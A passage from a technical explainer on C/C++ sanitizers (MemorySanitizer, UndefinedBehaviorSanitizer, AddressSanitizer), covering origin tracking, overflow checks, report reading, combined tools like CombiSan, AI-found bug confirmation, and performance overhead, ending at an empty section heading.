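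MemorySanitizer can also record where each undefined value came from, which is called origin tracking. Each allocation gets a 32-bit number, which the tool stores in another region of memory next to the shadow. When the result of an operation is undefined, it takes the number of one of the operation's undefined inputs. The report can then name the local variable or show the function calls that led to the `malloc`.

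A more detailed mode also records each time the program stored the value in memory. In an example from the 2015 paper, the function `func1` has a local variable that never gets a value. The program pushes it onto a small stack, moves it up one place, pops it, and returns it from `main`. The report works backwards:

| Event | Place |
|---|---|
| Use of the undefined value | `main`, line 19 |
| Store | `pop`, line 8 |
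| Store | `shift`, which `main` called on line 18 |
| Store | `push`, which `func1` called on line 14 |
| Allocation | `local_var` in `func1` |

Without origin tracking, the programmer would see only the first row, a `return` statement with nothing wrong in it. `func1` would not appear because it had already finished by then.

In the detailed mode, MemorySanitizer creates a new number each time the program stores an undefined value. This number represents the previous one and the current chain of function calls, so a single number encodes the whole history. These histories can be long, averaging 76 stores in the graphics program povray. MemorySanitizer records only the first six stores and limits how often the same chain of calls can appear in new histories.

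The report can be incomplete because every four bytes of memory share one number. If those bytes contain undefined data from two places, the report shows only the more recent source. Even a full history can't show where the program should have initialized the value, because that depends on what the programmer intended.

Origin tracking is off by default, according to comments in LLVM's source code. It slows the program further, so it makes sense to turn it on (with `-fsanitize-memory-track-origins`) only when a report is hard to understand. In 2005, Seward and Nethercote wanted the same feature for Memcheck but could see no way to provide it with acceptable overhead. Memcheck now has it, though for local variables it can identify only the function.

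### Why every library needs rebuilding

MemorySanitizer's main practical weakness is that its record is right only if every write to memory updates it. Here the program calls a library that someone compiled without the tool:

```c
char name[32];
read_name(name);          /* the library fills in the name */
if (name[0] == 'A')       /* false alarm */
    puts("Found");
```

The library writes to `name`, but its code has no instructions to update the shadow, so the shadow bits are still 1. MemorySanitizer reports the `if`, although the value is initialized. If the library instead copies undefined data over defined memory, the shadow bits stay 0 and the tool misses any later use of that data.

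AddressSanitizer works much better with uninstrumented libraries. Its record changes mainly when the program allocates or frees memory, and an ordinary library does this through the replacement `malloc` and `free`, so the record stays correct. AddressSanitizer doesn't check the library's own accesses, so it can miss bugs there, but apart from the container problem, these libraries don't cause false alarms. For someone using the tool to find bugs, misses are preferable to false alarms. Marini and colleagues report that fuzzing a moderately complex program under MemorySanitizer with uninstrumented libraries produces an "astounding number of false positives" within minutes.

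MemorySanitizer reduces the problem by intercepting common C library functions and updating the shadow for them. The 2015 version intercepted close to 300. Marini and colleagues count 106 interceptors specific to MemorySanitizer and another 601 that it shares with other LLVM sanitizers. The programmer has to rebuild everything else with instrumentation, including the C++ standard library. LLVM also advises replacing embedded assembly code that writes to memory with ordinary C or C++.

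The attribute `no_sanitize("memory")` turns off MemorySanitizer's reports in a function, but the compiler may still add code there to keep the shadow correct. A stronger attribute, `disable_sanitizer_instrumentation`, removes all the added code, which can cause false alarms elsewhere.

In an operating system kernel, MemorySanitizer must also account for devices, such as network cards, that write directly to memory. According to the manual for the kernel version in CheriBSD, a research variant of the FreeBSD operating system, drivers should mark that memory as initialized.

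The amount of work depends on the project. Stepanov and Serebryany found it trivial for the compilers LLVM and GCC, which have no external libraries and no handwritten assembly. Google's server software had over 100 million lines of C++, but the company could rebuild nearly all of it. MemorySanitizer found more than 500 bugs there during its initial deployment, though it could not check tests that mixed C++ with Python or Java.

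To use MemorySanitizer on the Chromium browser, its developers had to rebuild over 50 Linux libraries. Chromium also translates JavaScript into machine code while it runs, and the compiler cannot instrument that code. The developers therefore had the browser generate code for a different processor and run it in a simulator compiled with MemorySanitizer. Fuzzing then found hundreds of bugs, but few projects could put in this much work. Fewer than half of the C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, support MemorySanitizer.

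### Checking the machine code instead

Memcheck doesn't have this problem, because it works on machine code and so covers every library. But it is slower, and machine code shows less of what the programmer meant.

C evaluates the second part of `A || B` only if the first is false. If evaluating `B` has no side effects, the compiler may generate faster code that evaluates `B` without first checking `A`. The machine code can then use an uninitialized `B` even though `A` is true, and a tool that analyzes only machine code reports a use that isn't in the source.

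Memcheck also keeps a single shadow bit for all the processor's condition flags, which record facts about the latest result, such as whether it was zero or negative. Code compiled by GCC sometimes tests the top bit of a value through the negative flag. If any lower bit is undefined, Memcheck treats all the flags as undefined and raises a false alarm. LLVM's internal code gives each comparison its own one-bit result, so MemorySanitizer can track each result separately.

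How much these false alarms matter depends on the scale of testing. When a developer ran Memcheck on the office suite OpenOffice, it found 102 problems, 96 of which involved undefined values. He saw only "a few" false positives with compiler optimization and none without it. Stepanov and Serebryany, who tested Chromium continuously, could tolerate very few false positives. They got stable results from Memcheck only at a low optimization level with some optimizations turned off, which made an already slow tool slower.

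Song and colleagues rate MemorySanitizer as more precise than Memcheck, with no false positives and few false negatives, provided that the whole program is instrumented. Its shortcut for comparisons can in fact cause a few false positives, but the need to instrument the whole program matters far more in practice. A programmer who depends on a closed-source library, or who wants to check one program once, will probably get a useful answer sooner from Memcheck. MemorySanitizer suits teams that can rebuild everything and want to run many tests.

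Marini and colleagues built QMSan to make checks on machine code fast enough for fuzzing. On most runs, it tracks only reads and writes and ignores the calculations in between. This produces many false alarms, so whenever a new alarm appears, QMSan runs the same input again with full tracking. If the alarm is false, QMSan ignores it in later runs. It identifies each alarm by the instruction that read the memory, the function calls that led there and the alarm just before it.

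In Marini and colleagues' experiments, 99.8% of runs needed only the light check. They used QMSan to look for new bugs in 15 programs, five of them proprietary and available only as machine code, and found 44 bugs in 13 of them. QMSan could still fail to report a real fault if it looked the same as an earlier false alarm, although they saw no case of this in their accuracy tests.

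## How UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks single operations

AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer both rely on shadow memory, but many other kinds of undefined behavior are easier to detect. For example, whether an addition overflows depends only on the two numbers. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, or UBSan, therefore has no shadow memory. The compiler inserts a test beside each risky operation, and most of these tests use only the operation's values and keep no record of the program's state.

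Clang had a few such checks in 2009, according to MaskRay's *All about UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, and GCC added its own version in 2013.

### A test beside the operation

The tool's documentation, LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, begins with a program that does this:

```c
int k = 0x7fffffff;    /* 2147483647, the largest int */
k += argc;             /* argc is 1 if the user gives no arguments */
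```

UBSan gives the file, line and column, and then the error:

```
signed integer overflow: 2147483647 + 1 cannot be represented in type 'int'
```

To detect this, Clang replaces the addition with an operation that returns both the sum and a flag for overflow. In C, the result would look roughly like this:

```c
int sum;
if (__builtin_add_overflow(k, argc, &sum))    /* true if the sum doesn't fit */
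    report_overflow(k, argc);
k = sum;
```

A compiler could instead test the numbers before adding them. If `argc` is positive, the sum overflows exactly when `k > INT_MAX - argc`. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Integer Overflow in C/C++*, tried both methods in an overflow checker that later became part of Clang. Checking the overflow flag was faster in only 13 of 21 benchmark programs, because the compiler was better at optimizing ordinary comparisons.

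A signed division `x / y` can go wrong in two ways:

```c
if (y == 0 || (x == INT_MIN && y == -1))
    report_division(x, y);
```

The second condition is needed because dividing the smallest 32-bit `int`, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the largest value the type can hold.

For a shift `x << y` on 32-bit numbers, the distance `y` must be between 0 and 31. The test treats `y` as unsigned, which turns a negative distance into a huge one, so a single comparison covers both limits. If `x` is signed, the compiler may also test whether the shift moves any 1 bits too far:

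```c
(unsigned)x >> (31 - y)
```

To check a left shift of a signed 32-bit integer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer shifts the original value right by 31 minus the shift distance, which keeps only the bits that would land in the sign bit or beyond it. In C99 and later versions of C, the result must be zero, so `1 << 31` triggers a report because `1 >> 0` is 1. According to comments in GCC's *c-ubsan.cc* (Polacek, 2013), C++11 to C++17 allow a 1 to move into the sign bit, and C++20 restricts only the shift distance, so the same line can be a fault in C but not in C++.

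UBSan checks an array index with one comparison. In the program with the four scores, the compiler adds the test `i < 4` before the read of `scores[i]`, so UBSan also reports the bad read that AddressSanitizer caught. If the program only takes the address `&scores[i]`, the test also allows 4, because C allows a pointer to the position just past the end of an array.

LLVM's compiler test *catch-undef-behavior.cpp* shows that the bounds check also covers an array inside a record if another field follows the array. The check can therefore catch some overflows that AddressSanitizer misses. In the record with a seven-character name and an administrator flag, UBSan would report a write to `name[7]`. It would not report the original bug, because that overflow happens in a call to `memcpy`, which contains no array index.

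Clang inserts nearly all these tests before it optimizes the program, whereas AddressSanitizer adds its checks after most optimizations. Dietz and colleagues first tried inserting them later, but LLVM's internal code doesn't distinguish signed from unsigned integers, and the overflow rules depend on that difference. Inserting the tests early also makes the compiler less likely to delete a faulty operation before anything checks it.

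### Checks that use type information

Some errors depend on what a pointer refers to. C++ programs often refer to an object of a specific class, such as `Circle`, through a pointer to a more general class, such as `Shape`. A programmer can use `static_cast` to turn the `Shape` pointer back into a `Circle` pointer, and the program doesn't check that the object is a circle. If the object is a square, the program will misread its contents.

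UBSan's `vptr` check looks for objects used as the wrong type. Each object of a class with virtual functions contains a pointer to a table that identifies the class. The check combines this pointer with the expected class into a single number, called a hash, and looks for it in a cache of 128 entries. If the hash isn't there, the program calls UBSan's library to examine the type properly. The cache is a stored record, but its purpose is to save time.

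The `function` check detects calls through a function pointer of the wrong type. The compiler stores a fixed 32-bit marker and a 32-bit hash of the function's type just before the function's code. Before an indirect call, the program compares the stored hash with the one for the pointer's type.

### Undefined or only suspicious

These are the main groups of checks in Clang. The option `-fsanitize=undefined` turns on many of them at once, but not all.

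| Group | Examples | In `undefined`? |
|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | Signed overflow, division by zero, bad shifts | Yes |
| Array bounds | Index outside an array of known size | Yes |
| Pointers | Null or misaligned pointers, overflow in pointer arithmetic | Yes |
| Invalid values | A `bool` that is neither true nor false | Yes |
| Control flow | A C++ function that ends without returning its value | Yes |
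| Function types | Call through a pointer of the wrong type | Yes |
| Object types | `vptr` | No |
| Suspicious integers | Unsigned wraparound, conversions that lose data | No |

The operations in the last row are legal, but programmers don't always expect their results. Dietz and colleagues found a bug caused by unsigned wraparound in an old version of the compression program gzip. Simplified, the code was:

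```c
if (to - from >= count)      /* all unsigned */
    memcpy(window + to, window + from, count);
```

`memcpy` works reliably only if the two regions don't overlap, and the condition is supposed to ensure this. But suppose `to` is 10, `from` is 12 and `count` is 5. The subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,294, so the program calls `memcpy` even though the regions overlap. gzip had this bug by 1993, and its developers fixed it in 2010. The subtraction is legal, so only the optional check for unsigned wraparound reports it.

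Conversions can cause similar surprises:

```c
short s = 32767;       /* the largest 16-bit value */
s = s + 1;
```

C performs this addition on `int` values, so the sum is 32,768 and nothing overflows. Storing it in `s` usually turns it into −32,768. The signed overflow check reports nothing, but an optional check on implicit conversions reports the lost data.

### What a false positive means here

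LLVM's documentation states that UBSan "is not expected to produce false positives" and advises anyone who sees one to look again. That is reasonable for the checks on undefined behavior, since the operation did break a rule. But developers may not want even a correct report. For example, many C programmers write `1 << 31` and get the value they expect. When Dietz and colleagues tested other people's programs, they left out such shifts because few developers knew the rule and bug reports would probably be unwelcome. These reports are still true positives, because a future compiler may treat the code differently.

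False positives are harder to define for the optional checks. A report of unsigned wraparound accurately describes what happened, but whether the wraparound is a fault depends on what the programmer intended, which UBSan can't determine. A false-positive rate for these checks therefore means little unless someone has examined each report and judged the intent behind the code.

Clang can leave out the checks for some common patterns, including `while (count--)` and overflow tests of the form `a + b < a`. If `a` and `b` are signed, leaving out the check only hides the report, and the compiler may still remove the overflow test from the program. The option `-fwrapv` prevents this by making signed overflow wrap around. A newer attribute lets programmers choose wrapping for a single type.

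### How common overflow is in real programs

Dietz and colleagues wanted to know how much overflow was intentional. They ran the 12 programs in SPEC CINT2000, a standard set of benchmarks, on the largest supplied inputs and examined by hand every overflow in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Eight programs overflowed, at 219 places in their code, of which 148 involved unsigned numbers and 71 signed ones.

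The vast majority were not bugs. Hashing, which scrambles data into a number, accounted for 128 of the 219. Another 37 were overflow tests that work only if signed numbers wrap around, and 25 were manipulations of individual bits. Dietz and colleagues found all four combinations of intent and legality:

| | Undefined | Defined |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Computing the largest `int` from `1 << 31` | Random numbers from unsigned arithmetic |
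| Unintentional | A cost estimate in GCC that becomes small when it should be huge | The gzip condition |

"Understanding Integer Overflow in C/C++" calls intentional but undefined overflows "time bombs", because the code works until a new compiler optimizes it on the assumption that overflow never happens. To find such code, the researchers modified their tool to return a random number from every undefined integer operation, which the standard permits. Of nine programs from a later SPEC set, two gave wrong output under the rules of older C and C++ standards, and six did under the stricter shift rules of C99 and C++11. SafeInt, a library for preventing integer overflow, had 43 undefined overflows, and it returned wrong results for some inputs when compiled with a newer version of GCC.

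For a broader sample, Dietz and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular source packages in the Linux distribution Debian in February 2013. Most failed to build with the tool or had no tests that ran the instrumented code. In the remaining 1,172 packages, the packages' own tests triggered overflow of some kind in 413 (35%) and undefined overflow in 197 (17%). These figures are lower bounds, since many of the test suites were small.

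The figure for undefined overflow depends heavily on shifts. Only 78 packages had an undefined overflow of any other kind, and C++20 has since made some of the shifts legal. Nobody sorted the Debian overflows by intent, so the evidence that most are deliberate comes only from the benchmarks, where the judgments were subjective. Still, a programmer who turns on the unsigned check in an existing project can expect many reports about code that works as intended. It seems better to start with the undefined group.

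### What happens when a check fails

By default, UBSan prints a report and lets the program continue. In MaskRay's example, a function doubles 1,073,741,824 two separate times, and the program prints −2,147,483,648 both times. UBSan reports the overflow only once because it suppresses repeated reports from the same place in the code. Continuing helps find many faults in one run, but an automated test may pass despite a fault unless it also checks for reports.

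Programmers can choose other responses, and can set them separately for each check:

| Response | What the program does | What the programmer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Continues after most faults | Place in the source, type of error, values involved |
| `-fno-sanitize-recover` | Exits | The same, but only for the first fault |
| `-fsanitize-minimal-runtime` | Continues, or stops if asked | Type of error and an address in the machine code |
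| `-fsanitize-trap` | Executes an instruction that normally ends the program | No message from UBSan |

Trap mode needs no UBSan library and adds much less code. A debugger can often recover the type of error, and recent versions of Clang can store a description in the program's debugging information. But when Clang optimizes, it merges all traps for the same check within a function, so the crash address doesn't identify the faulty line unless the programmer adds `-fno-sanitize-merge`.

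The minimal runtime is a small library for released software. *Minimal runtime for UBSan* (eugenis, 2017), the proposal that introduced it, gives security as the main reason. The ordinary library can write to arbitrary files and processes text that an attacker may control, so it could add vulnerabilities to a program. The replacement was about 50 lines long. It doesn't print source locations, values or chains of function calls, and it ignores UBSan's usual runtime settings. A developer can recover much of the missing information from debugging data and a crash dump, if the users' machines supply one.

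For production use, eugenis mainly intended UBSan to stop the program at the first error. In that mode, it works more like an exploit mitigation than a sanitizer. One reviewer called UBSan in production an oxymoron, an objection that makes sense for a tool that prints a report and lets the program continue. LLVM recommends either the minimal runtime or trap mode for security-sensitive software.

### What it misses

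UBSan performs only the checks the programmer has enabled. A clean run with `-fsanitize=undefined` is no evidence against bad casts or accidental unsigned wraparound, because that option leaves out the checks for both. Despite its name, UBSan also has no check for many kinds of undefined behavior, including most uses of uninitialized memory.

The usual bounds check works only when the compiler can see the array's size at the point of access. A pointer is enough to hide it:

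```c
int a[4];
int *p = a;
int x = p[i];          /* no bounds check, even if i is 10 */
```

The same happens when a function receives an array as an argument, because C passes only a pointer. Clang's `local-bounds` check can work out the size in the example above, but it isn't part of the `undefined` group because, according to MaskRay, it can be noisy. In LLVM's tests, the ordinary check also skips a one-element array at the end of a record. C programmers often put a short array there and allocate extra memory after it, so the array may be larger than its declared size. GCC makes a similar exception, which `-fsanitize=bounds-strict` removes.

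The type checks don't work when the data they need is missing. A class without virtual functions has no table pointer for `vptr` to read, and C objects never have one. The `function` check can't verify a call into a library if the library's compiler didn't store the type hash. Some pointer checks, including `null` and `alignment`, also skip data marked `volatile`, a label programmers use for memory that hardware may change.

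UBSan doesn't need its own shadow memory, so programmers can build a program with both UBSan and AddressSanitizer. AddressSanitizer catches many of the out-of-bounds pointer accesses that UBSan can't check.

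## Running an instrumented program and reading its reports

AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer share a limit. A check finds a fault only if the program reaches the faulty line with an input that triggers the fault. Reaching the line isn't enough:

```c
int counts[10] = {0};
counts[age / 10]++;    /* age is unsigned */
```

A test with an age of 42 runs this line and passes AddressSanitizer's check, because only an age of 100 or more makes the program write past the end of the array. The faults a sanitizer finds therefore depend heavily on where the inputs come from.

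### Where the inputs come from

The easiest inputs to use are the tests a project already has, since a programmer only needs to rebuild the program with a sanitizer and rerun them. But Song and colleagues point out that people mostly write tests with valid inputs, to check that the program does what it should, while attackers use invalid ones. Handwritten tests also rarely cover every path through the code.

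Fuzzers supply mostly invalid inputs and run without supervision once set up. They quickly find faults on paths that are easy to reach. The harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test, partly determines which paths those are. In *CombiSan* (USENIX Security 2026), Marini, Gorter and colleagues fuzzed OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. They found 6 uses of uninitialized memory with one of OpenSC's 12 harnesses, then 15 more with six of the others.

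Beta testers spread the work over many machines, but they mostly use a program's main features in ordinary ways. Mozilla tried this approach with Firefox. *Introducing the ASan Nightly Project* (2018) announced a version of the browser's daily test build that included AddressSanitizer and sent any reports to the developers. Mozilla had already used the tool in automated tests and fuzzing for more than five years, and now hoped to find memory corruption that happens during normal browsing and either causes no crash or causes one that developers can't explain.

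According to Mozilla's *ASan Nightly*, the slowdown was slight, but the build needed so much memory that users had to expect occasional restarts. The reports also usually lacked a way to reproduce the fault, whereas a failing test or a fuzzer supplies the input that caused it. Mozilla ended the project in July 2025 and now relies on a method that uses fewer resources by tracking a small random sample of memory allocations in ordinary copies of Firefox.

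The best early evidence on what these sources find comes from Chromium, whose developers began testing it with AddressSanitizer in May 2011. In the first ten months, the tool found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the browser and the libraries it uses. Serebryany and colleagues list them by type:

| Fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Use after free on the heap | 210 |
| Overflow on the heap | 73 |
| Overflow of a global variable | 8 |
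| Overflow on the stack | 7 |
| Overlapping regions in `memcpy` | 1 |
| Other errors, without a useful report | 13 |

Most of the reports came from fuzzing and from regular runs of the existing unit tests, which check small parts of the program. Only a few came from people using the instrumented browser by hand. Some of the faults had presumably been happening for a while in unit tests that passed. Use after free was the most common fault both in Chromium and in the other software that Serebryany and colleagues tested, but stack and global overflows made up a larger share of the faults in the other software.

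Google later offered the same combination of fuzzers and sanitizers to open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. Its total has since passed 50,000 bugs, according to Marini and colleagues. Some of these would have crashed the program without any sanitizer, so the total overstates what the sanitizers contributed.

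### Reading a report

LLVM's documentation shows a real AddressSanitizer report for a short C++ program, in which `new` and `delete[]` do the work of `malloc` and `free`. Here is the program with its array renamed:

```cpp
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
  int *numbers = new int[100];
  delete[] numbers;
  return numbers[argc];      // argc is 1
}
```

To get such a report, a programmer compiles the program with the sanitizer and runs it:

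```
clang++ -g -fsanitize=address example_UseAfterFree.cc
./a.out
```

The option `-g` stores the debugging information that links machine code to lines in the source. A separate program, `llvm-symbolizer`, uses it to translate addresses into file names and line numbers. If AddressSanitizer can't find that program, the user can set `ASAN_SYMBOLIZER_PATH` to its location.

These are the main parts of the report, in order:

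| Text in the report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `heap-use-after-free on address 0x7f7ddab8c084` | The type of fault and the address involved |
| `READ of size 4` | The program tried to read four bytes |
| `#0 0x403c8c in main example_UseAfterFree.cc:4` | Faulting stack: the read is on line 4, in `main` |
| `4 bytes inside of 400-byte region` | The read was for the second of the 100 integers |
| `freed by thread T0 here:` | Free stack: `main` called `delete[]`, at line 4 according to the report |
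| `previously allocated by thread T0 here:` | Allocation stack: `main` called `new[]` on line 2 |
| `ABORTING` | AddressSanitizer stops the program |

A stack here is a list of function calls. Entry 0 is the function that was running, entry 1 is the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program.

The report gives the wrong line for the free, which happens at the `delete[]` on line 3. An early version of the tool produced this report, using the address where the program would continue after the call, which belongs to the next line. LLVM has since fixed this, and one of its current tests, shown on Code Browser, requires the report to give the line of the `free` itself.

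AddressSanitizer can show the two older stacks because it recorded them when the block was allocated and when it was freed. The 2012 version kept the allocation stack in the redzone to the left of the block, so a smaller redzone had room for fewer calls. It wrote the free stack into the freed block, which the program was no longer allowed to use.

In this example, everything happens in `main`. In a browser, the three stacks may come from distant parts of the code, and the line that made the bad read may be correct. The allocation stack identifies the object, and the free stack shows which code released it. The programmer can then work out whether that code freed the object too early or some other code kept its pointer too long. An ordinary crash report has only the faulting stack, which is why Mozilla found AddressSanitizer's reports on use after free much easier to act on. If the thread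 numbers show that one thread freed the object and another used it, the likely cause is missing coordination between them.

A heap overflow report has no free stack, because the block is still in use. It shows how far outside the block the access fell. The allocation stack is often the best place to start, since the program may have requested too little memory.

A fuzzer can trigger the same fault thousands of times, so developers need to group the reports. Comparing their full text doesn't work well because memory addresses can change from run to run. Marini and colleagues grouped reports by the type and location of the error in one experiment, and by the top three entries of the faulting stack in another. They also examined the results by hand, because automatic grouping leaves some duplicates. One fault may appear under several stacks if different functions lead to it, and two faults may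 be grouped together if both occur in the same helper function.

Grouping reports is harder still when they come from different tools. The XML library libxml2 freed an object and later used its contents. AddressSanitizer reported this bug as a use after free, while MemorySanitizer reported it as a use of uninitialized memory.

### Why one build is usually not enough

A programmer can't put all three sanitizers into one build. AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer each need their own shadow memory, and the layouts are incompatible. Clang does allow MemorySanitizer together with UBSan, but the combination misses faults that MemorySanitizer would catch alone. Marini and colleagues give this example:

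```c
int uninit;
if (uninit + 1)
    return 1;
```

UBSan adds an overflow check to the addition. It apparently also marks the code it adds as exempt from other sanitizers, so MemorySanitizer stops tracking the undefined bits and doesn't report the `if`.

Thorough testing therefore takes at least two builds, one with AddressSanitizer and UBSan and another with MemorySanitizer. A test suite only needs to run once on each build, but a fuzzer generates different inputs in each run. It may generate an input that triggers a use of uninitialized memory while running the AddressSanitizer build, which can't detect the fault, and never generate that input for the MemorySanitizer build. Replaying saved inputs in the other build helps, but fuzzers normally save only those that crash the program or reach new code.

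Many projects skip some of the builds. Marini and colleagues found that 77% of projects in OSS-Fuzz used AddressSanitizer and 57% used UBSan. Only 218 of the 547 C and C++ projects, or 40%, used MemorySanitizer. OSS-Fuzz turned MemorySanitizer off for every project when it moved to a newer version of Ubuntu Linux, for which it had no ready-made instrumented libraries. Most projects have not turned it back on.

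Even within one build, a fault can hide others, because AddressSanitizer normally stops the program at the first one. Stopping makes sense after a bad write, since any later misbehavior may only be a result of the damage. But a minor fault that occurs in every run prevents testing of all the code that comes after it.

This happened with Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. One of its function pointers had a slightly different type from the function it pointed to, and every input triggered UBSan's check for this mismatch. By default, UBSan lets the program continue after a report, but fuzzers recognize faults by crashes, so in fuzzing UBSan usually has to stop the program. Every input therefore counted as a crash, and fuzzing could make no progress. Developers can turn off the check that keeps firing, as Marini and colleagues did for two other programs, but they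 then miss any other faults it would have found.

### Combining the three tools

CombiSan, a tool by Marini and colleagues, performs the checks of all three sanitizers in a single build. Its shadow memory holds two bits for every byte of program memory, as Purify's did in 1991. One bit shows whether the byte is forbidden and the other whether it is uninitialized. Both are zero for ordinary data, so CombiSan can check each read with a single test that all the shadow bits are zero.

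| State of the byte | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible and initialized | Passes | Passes |
| Accessible but uninitialized | CombiSan records it | Passes, and the byte becomes initialized |
| Forbidden | CombiSan records it | CombiSan records it |

A single bit would not be enough to distinguish uninitialized bytes, which a program may write to, from forbidden bytes, where a write is a fault. CombiSan adds code only to memory accesses and allocations, so it avoids the conflict between MemorySanitizer and UBSan and works alongside UBSan's unchanged checks.

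Like Purify, CombiSan detects every read of uninitialized memory, including harmless copies. To remove these false alarms, it runs the input again with a slower, more exact check, as QMSan does. CombiSan uses Valgrind for this check and runs it on a copy of the program without sanitizers, so nobody has to rebuild the libraries.

CombiSan also records every fault and lets the program finish processing the current input, instead of stopping at the first fault. The fuzzer then checks the recorded faults. It always counts an input that causes a bad memory access as a crash, but it reports each fault that UBSan detects only once and ignores it when later inputs trigger it. This change allowed fuzzing of Ghostscript to continue, which revealed three new faults of the kind UBSan detects.

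Marini and colleagues looked for new bugs in ten programs that OSS-Fuzz tests every day but without MemorySanitizer. They chose the ones in which OSS-Fuzz had recently found the most security bugs, and fuzzed each program five times for 72 hours. They found 81 new bugs in eight of the ten, and the developers confirmed all of them:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Use of uninitialized memory | 38 |
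| Bad memory access | 17 |
| Other undefined behavior | 13 |
| Crash that needs no sanitizer to detect | 13 |

The 38 faults are not surprising, because nobody had been checking these programs for uninitialized memory. The existing sanitizers would have detected the same faults given the right inputs, provided that MemorySanitizer could run on the program. The results are therefore better evidence that well-tested software still contains many bugs than that CombiSan detects faults other tools can't.

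Its clearer advantage is speed. In tests on eight other programs, CombiSan was on average 1.7 times as fast as running the same number of inputs through two separate builds, one with AddressSanitizer and UBSan and the other with MemorySanitizer. The gain varied widely. Calculated from the slowdowns in the paper, it was about 6% for the image encoder guetzli and about fivefold for the encryption library OpenSSL, which MemorySanitizer slows down severely.

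In those eight programs, CombiSan found every bug that the separate tools found except the one in libxml2. In 11 runs of 24 hours each, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggers that bug. When Marini and colleagues supplied one, CombiSan reported the fault correctly.

CombiSan doesn't yet handle multithreaded programs safely. Four program bytes share one shadow byte, so two threads that write to neighboring bytes at the same time can corrupt that shadow byte. CombiSan also depends on the second run to remove false alarms, so it suits fuzzing better than ordinary testing.

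### Confirming bugs that AI systems find

Sanitizers can also confirm suspected bugs, which in 2026 often come from AI systems. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments in which language models only read the code and produced too many false positives to be practical. Newer systems write and run a test case for each suspected bug, so they can discard the ones they can't reproduce. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe such a system at the AI company Anthropic. They write that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and that all 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla, which an earlier model had found, were real. A sanitizer can confirm only the kinds of fault it checks for, and it doesn't establish whether a bug is dangerous.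 Anthropic acknowledges that some of the test cases it submitted were not relevant to security. Mozilla usually doesn't build an attack to test whether a bug is dangerous, and instead assumes that an attacker with enough effort could exploit any use after free or out-of-bounds access that AddressSanitizer reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of a larger set of AI findings from open-source projects and judged 90.8% of those to be real vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't separate findings that a sanitizer had confirmed from the rest, so it doesn't show how much the confirmation helped.

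## What the checks cost, and cheaper versions for software in use

A sanitizer's slowdown limits how many runs a team can check and determines whether the checks can stay in a program after release. Song and colleagues found that developers widely use sanitizers with slowdowns below 3x and accept up to 20x in some cases, such as when they lack source code. Exploit mitigations rarely reach released software unless they slow it by less than 5%.

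### Slowdown and memory use

Most published measurements use SPEC CPU2006, a set of processor-heavy programs that includes a Perl interpreter, a compiler and a video encoder. The best-known figure for AddressSanitizer, a 73% slowdown, comes from the 2012 paper by Serebryany and colleagues. They used light settings: 32-byte redzones rather than the default 128 bytes, no quarantine, and no record of the function calls behind each allocation. Clang's documentation gives a typical slowdown of about 2x. Later measurements by Song and colleagues agree with that, as do those in *Debloating Address Sanitizer* by Zhang, Pang and colleagues, who used the default settings. *MTSan* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also gives a range for the memory used by Valgrind's Memcheck.

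| Tool | Running time | Memory | Benchmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer, light settings | 1.73x | 3.37x | SPEC CPU2006 | Serebryany and colleagues |
| AddressSanitizer | 1.99x | – | SPEC CPU2006 | Song and colleagues |
| AddressSanitizer, default settings | 2.08x | – | SPEC CPU2006, 18 of 19 programs | Zhang, Pang and colleagues |
| MemorySanitizer | 2.5x | 2x | Overall figures in the tool's paper | Stepanov and Serebryany |
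| MemorySanitizer | 2.53x | – | SPEC CPU2006 | Song and colleagues |
| UBSan, `undefined` group | 2.97x | – | SPEC CPU2006 | Song and colleagues |
| Memcheck | 19.6x | – | SPEC CPU2006, 18 of 19 programs | Song and colleagues |
| Memcheck | 17.42x | 3x to 10x | Time: C programs in SPEC CPU2017. Memory: general range | Chen and colleagues |

UBSan's `undefined` group adds tests to arithmetic, shifts, array indexes and pointer operations, which is why its overhead may seem high for a tool without shadow memory. Enabling only a few of these checks will reduce the overhead.

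### Where the time goes

Zhang, Pang and colleagues turned off AddressSanitizer's parts one after another to find out what makes it slow. The tool added 107.8% to the running time. The checks before memory accesses accounted for 86.5 of those percentage points, and the replacement memory allocator for 9.6. Most of the other parts, such as poisoning redzones and recording function calls, added two or three points each.

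They attribute the gap between their figure and the 73% measured in 2012 to the light settings used in the earlier test. Their breakdown suggests that the settings explain only part of the gap, because the features left out in 2012 add relatively little overhead. Differences in processors and compiler versions probably matter too.

The slowdown also varies a lot between programs. In tests by Song and colleagues, AddressSanitizer slowed a fluid simulation by 7% but made the Perl interpreter take 4.27 times as long. With UBSan, programs took between 1.24 and 9.16 times as long. Serebryany and colleagues found AddressSanitizer slowest on two text-processing programs, which request memory very often and make huge numbers of one- and two-byte accesses. Reading eight characters one at a time requires eight checks, while reading them together requires only one.

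Checking only writes reduced the 2012 slowdown from 73% to 26%. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *TECH-ASAN* that reads make up 85% of the instructions that need checks in SPEC CPU2006. But checking only writes misses every bad read, including reads that leak passwords or keys.

Memcheck is slower partly because Valgrind has to translate the machine code as the program runs. Song and colleagues cite a 25.7x slowdown on an older set of benchmarks, with 4.9x coming from Valgrind itself.

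### Where the memory goes

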